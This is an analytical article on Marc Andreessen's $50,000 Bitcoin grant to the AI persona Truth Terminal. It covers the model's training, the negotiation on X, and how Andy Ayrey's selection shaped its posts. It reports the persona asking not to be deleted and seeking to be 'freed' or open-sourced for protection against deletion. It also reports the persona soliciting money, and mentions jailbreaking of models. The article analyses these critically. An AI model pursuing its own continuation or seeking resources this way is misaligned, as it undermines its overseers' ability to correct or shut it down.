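# Marc Andreessen's $50,000 Bitcoin grant to the AI persona Truth Terminal

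## Truth Terminal, Andy Ayrey and Marc Andreessen before the grant

Truth Terminal is an AI persona that has posted on X as @truth_terminal since 17 June 2024. Andy Ayrey, an artist and independent researcher in New Zealand, built it on a fine-tuned language model. In the second week of July 2024, the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen bargained with the account in public posts, then sent $50,000 in Bitcoin to an address posted on the account. He later called the payment a "no-strings attached grant", Walker reported in *An AI became a crypto millionaire* (BBC, October 2025). The story reached a much wider audience in October 2024, after an anonymous person created the memecoin GOAT and Truth Terminal endorsed it. Most of what outsiders know about how the persona was made comes from Ayrey, and Walker warns that many details are hard to confirm.

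### The model and its maker

A language model is a program trained on text that generates new text one word or part of a word at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every piece it could add and uses those probabilities to pick one. After only its first round of training, a model simply continues the text it receives. In an example from the online publication Pirate Wires, a user who asks for help with homework might get back "I have to get it done tonight", which is a plausible continuation but doesn't help the user.

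Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a chosen set of texts, which changes the model's style and the subjects it tends to write about. AI companies use it to turn a raw model into a polite assistant, but one person can also do it at home. In *Replacing my best friends*, Willison describes a programmer who extracted a group chat's messages from a Mac and used them to fine-tune a model that could simulate the conversation.

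The Information describes Ayrey as an artist and web designer in rural New Zealand who likes to tinker with language models, though Walker places him in Wellington. Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?* quotes him as "not a crypto person at all". Early in 2024 he began long conversations with Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus. According to Walker, he used them as a kind of diary, covering memes, past relationships and his experiences with plant-based psychedelics, and he also tried to talk Claude into saying things it should not. In March he launched Infinite Backrooms, a website that publishes endless automated conversations between two copies of Claude Opus. One of those conversations produced a mock religion around "Goatse", an obscene shock meme that internet pranksters have shared since 1999.

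According to the account Ayrey gave Pirate Wires, he next planned to make a copy of himself that could keep talking to Claude in his place, by fine-tuning a model on his own side of the conversations. A mistake in his code filled the training set mostly with moments when he had said something that made Claude refuse. He had wanted a curious and reflective double, but got what Pirate Wires describes as a nihilistic, attention-seeking, teenage version of himself. The underlying model was from Meta's Llama series, which anyone can download and alter.

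*Truth Terminal: A reconstruction of events*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a different account of the training data: about 500 of the strangest Infinite Backrooms conversations, plus a paper on the Goatse religion that Ayrey had drafted with Claude's help. That would make the persona a distillation of Claude at its oddest, whereas the first account makes it a distorted version of Ayrey. In *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, an interview by the Collective Intelligence Project, Ayrey recalls that the new model began to speak to him the way he speaks, which favours the first account. But he also puts the training data at "maybe 500 megabytes". If he meant plain text, that is about 80 million words, far more than one man types in a few months, so most of it was probably machine-written.

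The LessWrong post also states that Ayrey had fine-tuned Claude Opus on material from 4chan, an anonymous and notoriously crude message board. Pirate Wires reports that he steered Claude only through conversation and prompts. Outsiders could use Claude Opus only through Anthropic's service, so the Pirate Wires version is easier to believe.

### Which model was running in early July

Several later accounts name Llama 3.1 as Truth Terminal's underlying model, and the LessWrong post specifies the version with 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). But Meta released Llama 3.1 on 23 July 2024, about two weeks after Andreessen paid, so it cannot have produced the posts he was answering.

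CIP's interview gives the model only as "Llama 70b", with no version, as does Andreessen's own description in a podcast he recorded in October 2024 with his business partner Ben Horowitz. ChainCatcher's *a16z Talks GOAT* (2024) contains a reworked text of that conversation, which is reliable for the gist but not for his exact words. Llama 3, the generation before 3.1, was available by early July. Willison published instructions for using it on 22 April, and AI News lists a story-writing model that a third party had built on its 70-billion-parameter version, apparently in June. Llama 2, from 2023, also had a 70-billion-parameter version. The persona of early July therefore ran on a 70-billion-parameter Llama older than 3.1, most likely Llama 3, though the evidence does not rule out Llama 2. Ayrey may have moved it to Llama 3.1 afterwards, which would explain why people writing in the autumn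 named that version.

*Truth-terminal*, an entry in the online meme encyclopedia Know Your Meme, says the bot runs on Claude 3. This contradicts every account that draws directly on Ayrey or Andreessen, and probably confuses the persona with the Claude conversations behind it.

### The first three weeks on X

Ayrey describes the launch as a response to the model's own output. He told CIP that in their first conversations, the model produced lines about not wanting him to delete it and feeling sad when he switched it off. He has said elsewhere that he decided to play a gullible researcher whom a language model manipulates into doing its bidding. Part of that game was an X account where the model could post appeals to the public, although Ayrey approved the posts before they went out.

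Truth Terminal's first post, on 17 June, read "hello I am online and ready to dispense truths". It received 40 likes in four months, according to Know Your Meme. Pirate Wires puts the launch in July, which must be wrong because this post came earlier.

For the first two and a half weeks the account was fairly tame. The LessWrong post, which reviews the timeline, found general thoughts, memes and light-hearted remarks up to 4 July, and no mention of Goatse or 4chan. Know Your Meme's *Billionaire Marc Andreessen Gives An Artificial Intelligence LLM $50,000*, a news item from the week of the grant, describes the output as stream-of-consciousness philosophical musings. The LessWrong post also quotes, without a date, a post that recounts a dream of being a machine-learning model stuck in a loop and ends with relief at waking up human.

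On 5 July the account announced that 4chan's /x/ board would replace X as the place where it mainly looked for fresh material, and its vocabulary became cruder the same day. It first mentioned Goatse on 7 July according to Know Your Meme, or in the early hours of 8 July according to the LessWrong post, a difference that time zones could easily explain. Andreessen first posted publicly about the bot on 8 July, hardly a day after it took up the theme that later made it famous.

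Replies from other users affected what the persona wrote next. Andreessen said on the podcast that Ayrey had let the model read the responses to its posts and had given it a form of memory, whereas most chatbots of the time began each conversation afresh. He added that anyone who talked to it, including himself, was influencing how it developed.

Truth Terminal's early audience was small. Know Your Meme mentions AI enthusiasts and followers of effective accelerationism, or "e/acc", a movement that wants technology, and AI above all, to advance as fast as possible with few restraints. Ayrey reportedly said the account had about 40 followers when Andreessen came across it. The Information gives the number as "only a few dozen", and Pirate Wires counts Andreessen among the first few dozen.

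It is harder to date when Andreessen found the bot. He recalled late spring, which would have to mean within days of 17 June, but his memory for dates was loose. In the same conversation he said the account had been on X for eight or nine months, when it had been there for four. Pirate Wires reports that the account had 8,000 followers after its first week online and that Andreessen and the bot were negotiating within that week. Once the launch is dated to June, this "first week" looks more like the week of the grant, when Andreessen was talking to the bot in front of his own large following. The figure of 40 followers dates from when he noticed the account and is little guide to the size of its audience when he paid.

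### Marc Andreessen

Andreessen, born in 1971, co-wrote Mosaic, the first web browser to show pictures within the page, while he was at the University of Illinois. In 1994 he co-founded Netscape, whose browser made the web popular with the general public. He became famous at 24 when the company went public a year later. He and Horowitz founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, also known as a16z, in 2009. A 2022 estimate put his fortune at $1.35 billion, and $50,000 is less than 0.004 percent of that.

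Andreessen also sits on the board of Meta, which develops Llama, and he mentioned his seat when he told podcast listeners that Ayrey had used a Llama model. This is only a weak connection, since anyone may download Llama.

Andreessen had published his views on AI well before he came across the bot. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay from June 2023, he accused critics of unregulated AI of stirring up a moral panic, and compared people who want regulation because AI might threaten human survival to a cult. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published that October, argued that society should do everything it can to speed up technological progress. Many readers took it as a founding text of effective accelerationism, so Andreessen was already a hero in the circle where Truth Terminal gained its first followers. The manifesto ends with a list of "patron saints" that includes the philosopher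 Nick Land. On the podcast, Andreessen said he believed that Ayrey had trained the bot on Land's complete works. Neither Pirate Wires nor CIP mentions any of Land's books in the training data.

Andreessen was enthusiastic about cryptocurrency and also had a business interest in it. Andreessen Horowitz launched a $2.2 billion cryptocurrency fund in 2021 and another of $4.5 billion in 2022. Its holdings included Solana, the network on which GOAT would later trade. Paying a stranger in Bitcoin was ordinary for Andreessen, and it suited Truth Terminal, which could not easily open a bank account.

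### What a Bitcoin payment shows

A Bitcoin address is a string of letters and digits to which anyone can send money, much like an account number. Each address has a private key, a secret number needed to authorise payments from it. Software derives the address from the key by a calculation that nobody can feasibly reverse, so the owner can publish the address without revealing the key. To spend the money, the owner's software uses the key to produce a digital signature, which the computers of the Bitcoin network check before accepting the payment. A wallet is the software or device that manages the keys. The coins exist only as entries in a shared record, not in the wallet.

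Anyone can read Bitcoin's public ledger. Each entry gives the amount in bitcoin, the sending and receiving addresses and the approximate time. The $50,000 was a little under one bitcoin at that week's prices. An entry is good evidence that money moved and when, and it could settle small discrepancies in the press. For example, Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* (2024) dates the payment to 9 July, while International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding* places the exchange of posts on the Wednesday, which was the 10th.

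The ledger contains no names, however. Anyone can create an address in seconds without showing identification, and the owner does not have to do anything to receive money there. An observer cannot tell who holds the private key, how many people have a copy, or whether a person or a program triggered a given payment. An address in a post by @truth_terminal proves only that a person or some software put it there. Andreessen recalled that the model's output had mentioned a Bitcoin wallet before one existed, and that Ayrey then set one up.

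## The exchange on X and why Andreessen paid

### Two days of posts

Ayrey first brought up money when he posted Truth Terminal's plan for spending an imaginary $5 million. On 8 July, Andreessen shared the post and added "FREE @truth_terminal". Know Your Meme lists this as the first contact between Andreessen and the bot on X. The bot's account replied by repeating the plan.

Later the same day, the account posted that "marc and I are having a conversation about buying me and releasing me". The post then ruled out a sale and said the bot instead wanted a "mandate" requiring others to respect its intentions, which it listed as making fart jokes, writing poetry and contemplating the "goatse singularity".

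Andreessen replied, "I thought you wanted to buy me." The two had evidently joked already about the bot buying him, perhaps with some of the $5 million. The bot agreed that it had wanted to at first. According to International Business Times, it now preferred to "set up a dynamic where you have an obligation to release me", or an equally good model, as open source. This means publishing the model's files so that anyone can download, run and change it.

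Andreessen then brought up a "grant instead of an investment" and asked what the bot needed to fulfil its goals. The bot listed its own processor, further training and a cash reserve, with price ranges for the last two. It also wrote that it planned to launch a crypto token that only people who had engaged with it enough could buy. Andreessen called the terms "acceptable" and asked for a Bitcoin address. After the account posted one, he sent $50,000 and wrote that he looked forward to news of the bot's projects. Ayrey publicly confirmed that Andreessen had sent the money.

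Pirate Wires quotes another reply, in which the bot wrote that it was "OK with making money" but only in a way "aligned with my core goals". The publication presents this as a cautious acceptance of the $50,000, but that would be an odd response to a grant, which does not require anyone to make money. The reply would make more sense as an answer to an earlier message from Andreessen, when an investment was still possible. If so, the bot may have accepted the final offer unconditionally.

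The account had also posted that it would set up a Discord server, a kind of group chat, and "pay some humans to help me out". Know Your Meme reported that by the following afternoon, other users were replying to the bot to ask for work.

The bot's replies also reflect choices by Ayrey, who told CIP that he selects among the branches of text the model produces. Ayrey, who would receive the money, therefore helped shape the replies that led to the grant.

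### 9 July or 10 July

Andreessen paid on the evening of Tuesday 9 July, American time, which was already Wednesday 10 July for Ayrey in New Zealand. Know Your Meme's news item, published at 2:16 p.m. New York time on Wednesday, places the payment "last evening", which matches the Tuesday date in Protos. International Business Times gives the date as Wednesday, which is also correct for much of the world, since 8 p.m. on Tuesday in New York was 1 a.m. on Wednesday in London and noon on Wednesday in New Zealand.

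Time zones don't explain everything, however. If the announcement about buying and releasing went out on 8 July in the United States, the date in Know Your Meme's encyclopedia entry, it was not yet Wednesday anywhere on Earth. International Business Times evidently combined two days of events into one, as did the Know Your Meme news item, which dates the whole conversation to 9 July. Most likely, the jokes about buying and releasing began on 8 July and the grant followed on the evening of 9 July. Andreessen paid less than 48 hours after his first public post about the bot.

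### From a sale to a grant

In July 2024, a buyer could only have bought the files of the fine-tuned model and perhaps the X account, both of which Ayrey controlled. An investor would normally have received shares in a company, but nobody has described a company behind Truth Terminal at that time. According to Pirate Wires, Ayrey did not set up a foundation that could enter into contracts on the bot's behalf until January 2025.

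Both of the bot's alternatives to a sale would have put duties on Andreessen. Under the "mandate", whoever paid would have to respect the bot's aims. Under the second proposal, Andreessen would have to make sure that the bot, or a model as good, became open source. He took up neither idea. His grant met the objection to a sale because it gave him no ownership, but it also gave him no duties. In the posts that reporters quoted, he never promised to release the model, and he could not have released it without Ayrey.

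After Andreessen asked what the bot needed, it stopped demanding release. The terms he called "acceptable" were a short budget and a plan for a token. The bot took the money without returning to the obligation it had wanted earlier. A person who cared about being free would probably have raised the subject again before accepting. A language model was likely to answer a question about needs with a list of needs. Andreessen's questions steered the negotiation at least as much as any preference the model had expressed.

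Andreessen also proposed the grant, asked for the list, approved it and requested the address. He seems to have set the total as well, since no report quotes the bot asking for $50,000. The bot refused to sell, offered the two alternatives and gave the separate prices. It is unclear which of them first suggested buying the other.

On its own, the thread suggests that the bot talked Andreessen out of a purchase, but he gave a different reason for choosing a grant on the October podcast with Horowitz. According to ChainCatcher's text of the conversation, when the bot began to talk about funding, he first thought of sending it a term sheet, a short document setting out how much a venture capitalist will invest and what share of the company he will get in return. He dropped the idea because he was dealing with a random bot that had plenty of ideas but no coherent business plan.

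If Andreessen's own explanation is right, he would probably have given a grant whatever the bot had written about mandates. The bot's refusal may have influenced how he worded his offer in public, but his explanation is more convincing because there was nothing for him to invest in.

### Release, dignity and protection

Andreessen introduced the word "free" in the exchange on X. The bot could read responses to its posts, so his comment may have been part of the text the model used to generate its next posts. The announcement about "releasing me" came later that day. But Ayrey told Pirate Wires that the model had expressed a wish to get itself onto other computers before it was on X, so Andreessen's comment probably reinforced a tendency that the model already had.

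Some early retellings made the payment sound as if it were meant to help the bot escape. A Know Your Meme news headline described the bot as using the money to "Free Itself". In *AI #72*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that one purpose of the grant was to let the bot "spread in the wild".

In the posts that reporters quoted, the bot asked Andreessen to commit to releasing it as open source. Unlike an escape, this would have happened with permission. Publishing a model gives it lasting protection against deletion, because the developer cannot delete copies that strangers have already downloaded. Publication would also have allowed any of those strangers to retrain the bot into something else.

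In ChainCatcher's text, Andreessen recalls a more elaborate version of the bot's ambitions. He says it was obsessed with forests and wanted to buy its own server farm in one, where it could live at leisure by a stream. He also says it hoped to raise money for GPUs, the chips that run large AI models, to break free of its constraints. He tells this as a funny story and does not describe the $50,000 as payment for the bot's freedom.

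In a post that Know Your Meme quoted the day after the grant, the bot called itself "a being, of sorts" and demanded respect and dignity. It said people must protect it from destruction, cancellation, commodification and tokenisation, which means turning something into units that people can trade as cryptocurrency. During the negotiation, however, the bot had announced a token of its own.

A sympathetic reader could reconcile the two if Truth Terminal objected only to tokens that other people controlled. Its reason for restricting sales supports this a little. It wrote that only people with "a genuine interest in seeing me grow" would then be in a position to sabotage it. But a model can easily contradict itself from one post to the next, so the posts may not reflect a settled policy. Ayrey later told CIP that language models "put on really good simulations of people", and that there was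 a deep risk of users feeling that the models have a soul.

Andreessen used the same slogan for another chatbot four weeks after the grant. The essayist Gwern records that he posted "FREE SYDNEY" on 6 August. Sydney was the internal name of the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in February 2023. It became notorious for insulting users and declaring its love for a journalist, and Microsoft then restricted it. "FREE SYDNEY" most naturally meant lifting the restrictions on what the chatbot could write. "FREE @truth_terminal" probably had a similar sense, although that demand was odd because the two podcasters described the bot as almost unfiltered.

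### Whether the bot asked for money

In the fuller sequence reported by International Business Times, Andreessen suggested a grant and asked what the bot needed, and the bot replied with its prices. A common short version leaves out his question and says that an AI asked a billionaire for money and got it. Pirate Wires comes close to this version, reporting that the AI said it needed funds and that Andreessen then offered $50,000.

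Some evidence supports the short version, in which the bot asked for money. Ayrey's original post already included the bot's plan for spending an imaginary $5 million, and the bot repeated the plan to Andreessen when he commented on it. The plan was not a request, but a rich reader could easily have taken it as a hint. Andreessen also recalled on the podcast that around July the model began to say it needed funding for its goals and plans. If he remembered the order correctly, the appeals came before his offer. But he may just as well have been thinking of the $5 million plan, or of the list he himself had requested.

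The bot advertised expensive ambitions, and Andreessen invited it to turn them into a budget. He approached the bot, so it showed much less initiative than an AI that picked out a wealthy person, approached him and won him over. The Information describes Andreessen following the account "seemingly out of nowhere", then chatting and joking with it and flattering it. The post that prompted his first public comment came from Ayrey's account, not the bot's.

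### What Andreessen checked

Andreessen said on the podcast that he had at first suspected Ayrey was a comic genius who wrote the bot's posts himself. He sent Ayrey private messages to find out. Ayrey replied with many conversation logs, including some from his training of the model, which persuaded Andreessen that the bot really produced this kind of text. Otherwise, he reasoned, Ayrey had to be either the funniest person in the world or a man with a lot of free time.

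ChainCatcher's text attributes part of this story to Horowitz, but the speaker must be Andreessen. A few lines later, Andreessen says Ayrey sent him the logs, and Horowitz asks him whether he negotiated with the bot on X. The translation also garbles names, rendering Goatse as "gochi" and the coin Goatseus Maximus as "Go CS Maximus".

The logs were reasonable evidence against a simple hoax. Pirate Wires reports 9,000 conversations in Infinite Backrooms, and although some may be later than July 2024, nobody writes that much by hand as a joke. The logs were weaker evidence about the posts on X. Ayrey supplied them himself, and they could show that the model was able to write in this style, but not how any particular post was produced. He could still have prompted the model towards a subject, discarded nine answers and published the tenth. To rule that out, Andreessen would have had to run the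 model himself or watch Ayrey run it, and he doesn't mention doing either in his account.

Andreessen's account of the timing also needs correcting. He paid only 22 days after the bot's first post, but his story reads as if the grant followed the few months of private messages he said he exchanged with Ayrey.

Andreessen was most likely counting up to the time of the podcast. From late June to late October is about four months, so most of the correspondence would have taken place after the payment. He said that he came across the bot first and wrote to Ayrey because he doubted it, so he probably didn't already know Ayrey through Infinite Backrooms, which went online in March. Any check he made on the X account before paying must therefore have taken no more than about three weeks. That was hardly careless for a gift so small relative to his fortune, but it was much shorter than "a few months"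 suggests.

### Why he paid

Amusement is the best-documented reason for the payment. Andreessen said he found the bot very funny and relaxing to talk to. Mowshowitz wrote in the week of the payment that Andreessen had paid "mostly because it is funny".

Andreessen also said on the podcast that the payment was one of the small research grants he and his firm had been giving to independent programmers who experiment with language models outside the big companies. His examples were Ayrey and Pliny, a hacker known for quickly getting newly released models to break their rules. He compared them to the hackers of the early internet and the first inventors of cars and telephones, and said that clever people who explore a technology this way often produce breakthroughs.

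Andreessen Horowitz has a funding programme for this kind of work, but the $50,000 grant seems to have been Andreessen's personal decision. He spoke of it as money he had personally given, and did not describe the application or review that a formal programme usually involves. The notes to Andreessen and Horowitz's episode *How An AI Bot Became a Crypto Millionaire* also say that "he decided to grant it" the Bitcoin. ChainCatcher's headline, which refers to "the AI We Funded", leaves it unclear whether he or the firm paid.

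Andreessen also liked Truth Terminal because he preferred unfiltered models. He complained that the big companies' chatbots sounded like a mix of the most annoying schoolteachers and the worst human resources staff, and that they reprimanded users for the slightest departure from the norm. The two podcasters blamed this on the AI safety movement, which they thought had set off a frenzy of speech suppression. They admired hackers who wanted to make language models funny again. Truth Terminal told jokes that no large AI company would have allowed its chatbot to tell, so supporting it was consistent with Andreessen's position.

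Andreessen gave these reasons three months after the event, when he had reason to choose his words carefully. GOAT had just reached a value of about $300 million, and the podcast opened with a disclaimer that neither he nor his firm had any connection with the coin. That would have been harder to say if he had owned a stake in the bot. ChainCatcher's phrase "unconditional grant" is probably "no-strings attached grant" translated into Chinese and back, and the description was convenient for him. But he had publicly proposed a "grant instead of an investment" in July, three months before the coin existed, so he did not invent the distinction afterwards.

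The two men also used the story to promote cryptocurrency. They imagined bots that would raise money to make films, buy training data or find good sites for solar panels. They argued that such bots would need cryptocurrency because existing payment systems serve transactions between people. They also complained that American regulators left worthless memecoins alone while prosecuting tokens with real uses. They made these arguments in October, and there is little sign that Andreessen had them in mind in July, beyond his choice of Bitcoin and his acceptance of the bot's plan for a token.

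In the July exchange, the bot announced its token before Andreessen had agreed to pay anything. Andreessen and Horowitz later reversed this order in their notes to the episode, writing that the money "sparked Truth Terminal's ambition to launch its own token".

Andreessen acknowledged that the payment amounted to sending money to Ayrey, although he maintained that he had really negotiated with the bot. About a week before the podcast came out, Protos had argued that he knew he was giving the money to Ayrey, and that both men were playing up the bot's autonomy for fun. His remark confirms the first claim and makes the second more plausible. It also doesn't fit well with the episode's notes, which call Truth Terminal an "autonomous chatbot" that generates its content "independently".

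However, Andreessen received no stake, so Protos goes too far when it concludes that a venture capitalist had "invested in a human". The Information more accurately calls the gift an "apparent bid to help fund Ayrey's project". Andreessen said that he had negotiated with the bot, but whether that is right depends on how much of the bot's side of the conversation was Ayrey's work.

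## Who decided what the bot said

In July 2024 the language model wrote Truth Terminal's posts, and Ayrey chose which ones appeared on X. Both claims rest mainly on his word. It is plausible that the model wrote the posts, because his models had already produced a great deal of similar text. He also had little reason to invent his role in choosing them, since it weakens his claim that the bot had a will of its own. He has never said how many candidate replies to Andreessen he discarded, which makes it hard to judge how much the exchange shows about the model.

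### From prompt to post

A language model does nothing until it receives some text. Fabian Stelzer, a cognitive scientist who founded a platform for building AI agents, told Walker that such models are "kind of dead" between prompts. According to Andreessen, the text Truth Terminal received included other users' replies and some record of its earlier conversations.

One tweet can be traced to its prompt. *Truth Terminal: A reconstruction of events*, the LessWrong post on the timeline, reproduces part of the prompt for a tweet in which the model wrote about dreaming that it was a machine-learning model stuck in a loop. The session imitated a command line, a text-only screen where programmers type instructions. A help message showed the model how to post by writing "twitter post", followed by the text in quotation marks and, optionally, the web address of a picture. The message also warned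 in capital letters that the model sometimes got stuck on one thread of thought and should always return to Twitter. The model continued the session by writing the command, with the dream between the quotation marks.

After the model writes the command, other software has to recognise it and pass the text to X, and Ayrey could step in before that happened. He could also run the same prompt several times, read the different answers and approve one. The answers differ because a model chooses each piece of text partly at random. At a higher setting of what is called temperature, it picks unlikely pieces more often and the answers vary more. Once a post was public, it and the replies to it could become part of what the model read next, so Ayrey's choice also affected later candidates.

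The dream post dates from 20 October 2024, according to the posting time that X builds into each post's identification number, so the command format is evidence about the autumn. The only description for July is less specific. Know Your Meme reported on 10 July that Ayrey prompted the model and then posted what it wrote. He may already have been using the command by then, but nobody has shown that he was.

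The software that Walker described in October 2025 was more elaborate. Ayrey calls it World Interface and describes it as something close to a computer of the bot's own, with applications, web access and a way to reach other AI systems. The bot used it to read its X feed and generate responses, but still could not post without Ayrey. The coverage from July 2024 doesn't mention World Interface, so there is no basis for assuming that the bot had it while bargaining with Andreessen.

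The LessWrong post says the model could post "autonomously" from 17 June. Ayrey's statements from July contradict this, and he was in a better position to know.

### What Ayrey said about his role

Before the grant, Ayrey did not hide his connection with the bot. He called it "my little boy" in a public post, which its ID number dates to 4 July. Just after Andreessen paid, Ayrey wrote that the bot's "tweets are its own" but that he filtered them "to check for isms and infohazards", International Business Times reported. By "isms" he presumably meant racism, sexism and the like. An infohazard is information that does harm by spreading. In another post, which Know Your Meme dates to mid-July, he wrote that "there's no unsupervised posting yet".

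These statements undercut the claim in Protos' *Marc Andreessen's crypto-trading AI breakthrough is human-operated* that Truth Terminal's owner "kept his human decision-making quiet". Protos had reported in an earlier article on the grant that Ayrey admitted the bot often relied on human discretion. A fairer complaint would be that he disclosed the supervision but gave few details of how it worked.

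In October 2024, when GOAT traders were studying every post, Ayrey emphasised the bot's independence more. Ettinger reported in *Is an AI that developed its own meme-based religion* that Ayrey said he had the account's log-in details but did not post from it, and that he had deleted only two posts, both showing the Goatse image. On 20 October the account misspelt "groups", and traders concluded that a person had typed it. GOAT lost nearly 60 percent of its value before partly recovering, according to The Defiant's *Human-like Typo By AI Millionaire Nukes Token*. Ayrey responded that the bot "writes all of its own tweets" and that he did not "inject messaging into its prompting".

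He said the misspelling occurred because the bot's spelling got worse the longer it read X in one session. This is convincing, since a language model tends to match the carelessness of the text it is continuing. The traders had drawn a strong conclusion from very weak evidence. On the day of the typo, an X user gave a more sensible description in a note preserved by Birdwatch Archive (2024), saying that the bot writes its own content, which is "curated and posted by its human creator".

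Ayrey's October statement that he did not post to the account is harder to reconcile with the July description of him posting the model's output. Perhaps he meant that he never wrote posts himself, or software had taken over the posting by October. The two deletions are also slightly odd, because if he approved every post in advance, he should have caught an obscene picture before it went out. He may have changed his mind afterwards, or been checking less closely by the autumn than in July.

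He later described a more active role than filtering. "I select branches on this, find the salient parts and create completions", he told CIP after GOAT had made the bot famous. A completion is the text a model adds to its input, so he was probably describing repeated choices among the model's continuations. In 2025 he told Walker that letting the bot post by itself would be easy but "irresponsible". If it was about to post something truly horrible, such as a call to riot, he prompted it for more responses. Otherwise, he said, he tried to choose the answer that best represented the bot's intent. He said he couldn't "cheat" and had to let it tweet.

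### Why selection matters

Filtering and selecting can have very different effects on what the public sees. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 percent of the model's candidate replies contain requests for money. A curator who only filters might reject another 5 percent as offensive and publish the rest. Requests for money would then appear in 5 of every 95 published replies, or about 5.3 percent, so the public would get a fairly accurate idea of how often the model generates them.

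Now suppose that the curator reads 20 independent candidates before each post and is looking for a request. Each candidate has a 95 percent chance of not containing one, so the chance that none of the 20 does is 0.95^20, or about 36 percent. The chance of finding at least one is therefore

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64.

With 50 candidates, the chance that at least one contains a request for money rises to 92 percent. The curator can therefore usually publish such a request without writing it, even though the model rarely produces one.

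Selection changes what a reader can infer from the published post. If one model asks for money in 5 percent of its replies and another in half, a single unselected reply from the second is ten times as likely to contain a request, so seeing one is good evidence of a habit. If a curator searches 20 replies from each model for a request, the chance of finding one is 64 percent for the first and almost 100 percent for the second, a ratio of only about 1.6. Unless the reader knows about all the candidates, a published request therefore reveals very little about how often the model makes one. Selection can also hide a habit. If a model asked for money in 90 percent of its replies, a curator with 20 candidates would still find one without a request 88 percent of the time.

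Choosing among branches gives the curator even more influence, because he can steer a text while the model is still producing it. For example, if a post develops in three stages and one in five continuations at each stage goes the way the curator wants, the model alone would produce the wanted post 0.8 percent of the time. If the curator reads five continuations at each stage and follows one he wants when there is one, his chance of getting the post rises to about 30 percent. Reading 15 finished posts instead would give him a chance of about 11 percent.

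Nobody has published figures on how selectively Truth Terminal's posts were chosen, but people who ran similar accounts relied heavily on selection. Max Woolf, a data scientist quoted by Willison (2020), estimated that 30 to 40 percent of the tweets he generated with GPT-3 were usable as comedy, up from 5 to 10 percent with GPT-2. Followers of a curated account see only the successes, so they will overestimate how funny the model is. Truth Terminal ran on a newer model and may have required less selection. Still, Andreessen gave the grant largely because the posts amused him, and the person who chose them probably deserves some of the credit.

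What Ayrey selects for matters as much as how many replies he chooses from. If he read 20 replies and published the view that most of them expressed, a request that appeared in 5 percent of replies would almost never be published. Selection would then make the account more representative of the model. His promise to choose the answer closest to the bot's intent may mean something like this, but he would still have to judge what that intent is.

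He gave Walker one example, the endorsement of GOAT in October 2024. He said he asked the bot several times whether it endorsed or condemned the coin, saw it endorse the coin in "basically" all the branches, and approved the post. The LessWrong timeline puts 12 minutes between his public question and the bot's public answer, enough time for such a check. He didn't say how many branches he read, and the strength of the evidence depends on that number. A model that declined to endorse the coin 45 percent of the time would still produce five endorsements in a row about once in 20 attempts. Twenty in a row would be much better evidence, because even a model that declined only about 14 percent of the time would produce them just as rarely.

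Ayrey hasn't described a similar check on the replies to Andreessen. The bargaining lasted two days, so he had time to read many candidate replies. He also had a personal interest in the result. Ettinger reported that one of the published replies suggested the bot's creator "could also use a little bit of money as a stipend". The model may well have produced this by itself, but Ayrey allowed it to be posted.

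### What else Ayrey supplied

Ayrey's influence began with the training texts, although he didn't fully choose the result. His coding error gave him a cruder double than he wanted. He also told Walker that the fine-tuning only opened up the edgiest part of what Meta's model had already learned, because the bot's depravity and eloquence went far beyond anything he had discussed with Claude. He is probably right about where much of the material came from, but his texts still determined which part of the model's range became its usual manner. His prompting also shaped Claude's side of those texts, and according to a comment under the LessWrong post, he partly used other copies of Claude to do that prompting.

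The dream post suggests how a prompt can supply a subject without anyone intending it. The help message warned the model about getting stuck on one thread of thought, and the model then wrote about being stuck in a loop of repeated thoughts, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. Ayrey could truthfully say that he had not injected a message, since nothing in the quoted prompt asked for a post on that theme. But anyone who saw only the post might have thought the model was spontaneously reflecting on its own condition. The warning was presumably there because the model did repeat itself, so the post may have described its behavior accurately.

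The question about $5 million had a more direct effect on the exchange with Andreessen. Ayrey had asked the model what it would do with that sum, and a spending plan was the obvious answer. In a conversation that Ettinger quotes from Infinite Backrooms, Truth Terminal lists among its goals a "token launch to get $5MM". The conversation probably dates from July, although Ettinger presents it as the latest on the site in October. The bot says that it has "just" received Andreessen's grant and gives its following as 8,500, whereas the account had more than 63,000 followers by the time Ettinger wrote. Raising the sum in Ayrey's hypothetical question therefore seems to have become one of the bot's declared goals within days or weeks. The model's early plea not to be deleted also followed a question from Ayrey, who says he had asked how it was feeling.

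Ayrey also had the final say on whom the bot answered. The bot could not post unsupervised, so every reply to Andreessen needed Ayrey's consent, and he could ignore anyone else. How he sorted through the incoming messages in July is undocumented. According to Pirate Wires, memecoin promoters flooded the account after GOAT took off, and Ayrey eventually built a filter that reduced the bot's dealings with them. Before the filter existed, the bot once posted about a token after a user threatened to throw the bot into a bathtub with a microwave.

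Strangers could therefore also influence the bot, within whatever limits Ayrey set. When one tried to talk it into handing over the grant, Ayrey stepped in.

Ayrey was still withholding some of the model's writing from the public in 2025. He told Pirate Wires that he hoped to bring in a specialist in childhood trauma to talk to the bot, partly because of "some of the stuff that I don't let Truth Terminal tweet". He may have been joking about the trauma.

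### Whether the bot led Ayrey

Ayrey has never accepted that he simply controlled the bot. In July 2024 he said its "personality is extremely real". He told CIP that the model had persuaded him to act on its behalf through "the sheer force of its humor and stickiness". In 2025 he compared it to a badly behaved dog that was "walking me in a sense", especially once people started giving it money and encouraging it.

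By 2025 the account often posted dozens of times a day. If Ayrey had read 20 candidates for each of 40 posts, he would have read 800 texts daily. He probably did not routinely select so heavily, which suggests that the model could produce the persona's usual voice without much help. But he could easily have been more selective with a few replies to a billionaire who was offering money. The persona's general style is therefore better evidence about the model than any particular sentence in the negotiation.

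Ayrey's claim that the bot led him is weaker evidence of its independence. He had decided at the start to play a researcher whom a language model manipulates, so following its suggestions was part of the project, and he could still choose which ones to follow. He was less sure of the bot's status when CIP's interviewer asked about it. He wondered whether the agent was the model, the ideas that spread from it, or "the actual bot itself", which he described as working through his own selection of branches. By that description, Ayrey's choices partly determined what the bot said when it negotiated with Andreessen.

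Ayrey also told Walker that Andreessen paid only after he became convinced that the bot was truly autonomous. The bot was not truly autonomous while Ayrey was approving its posts.

### The missing logs

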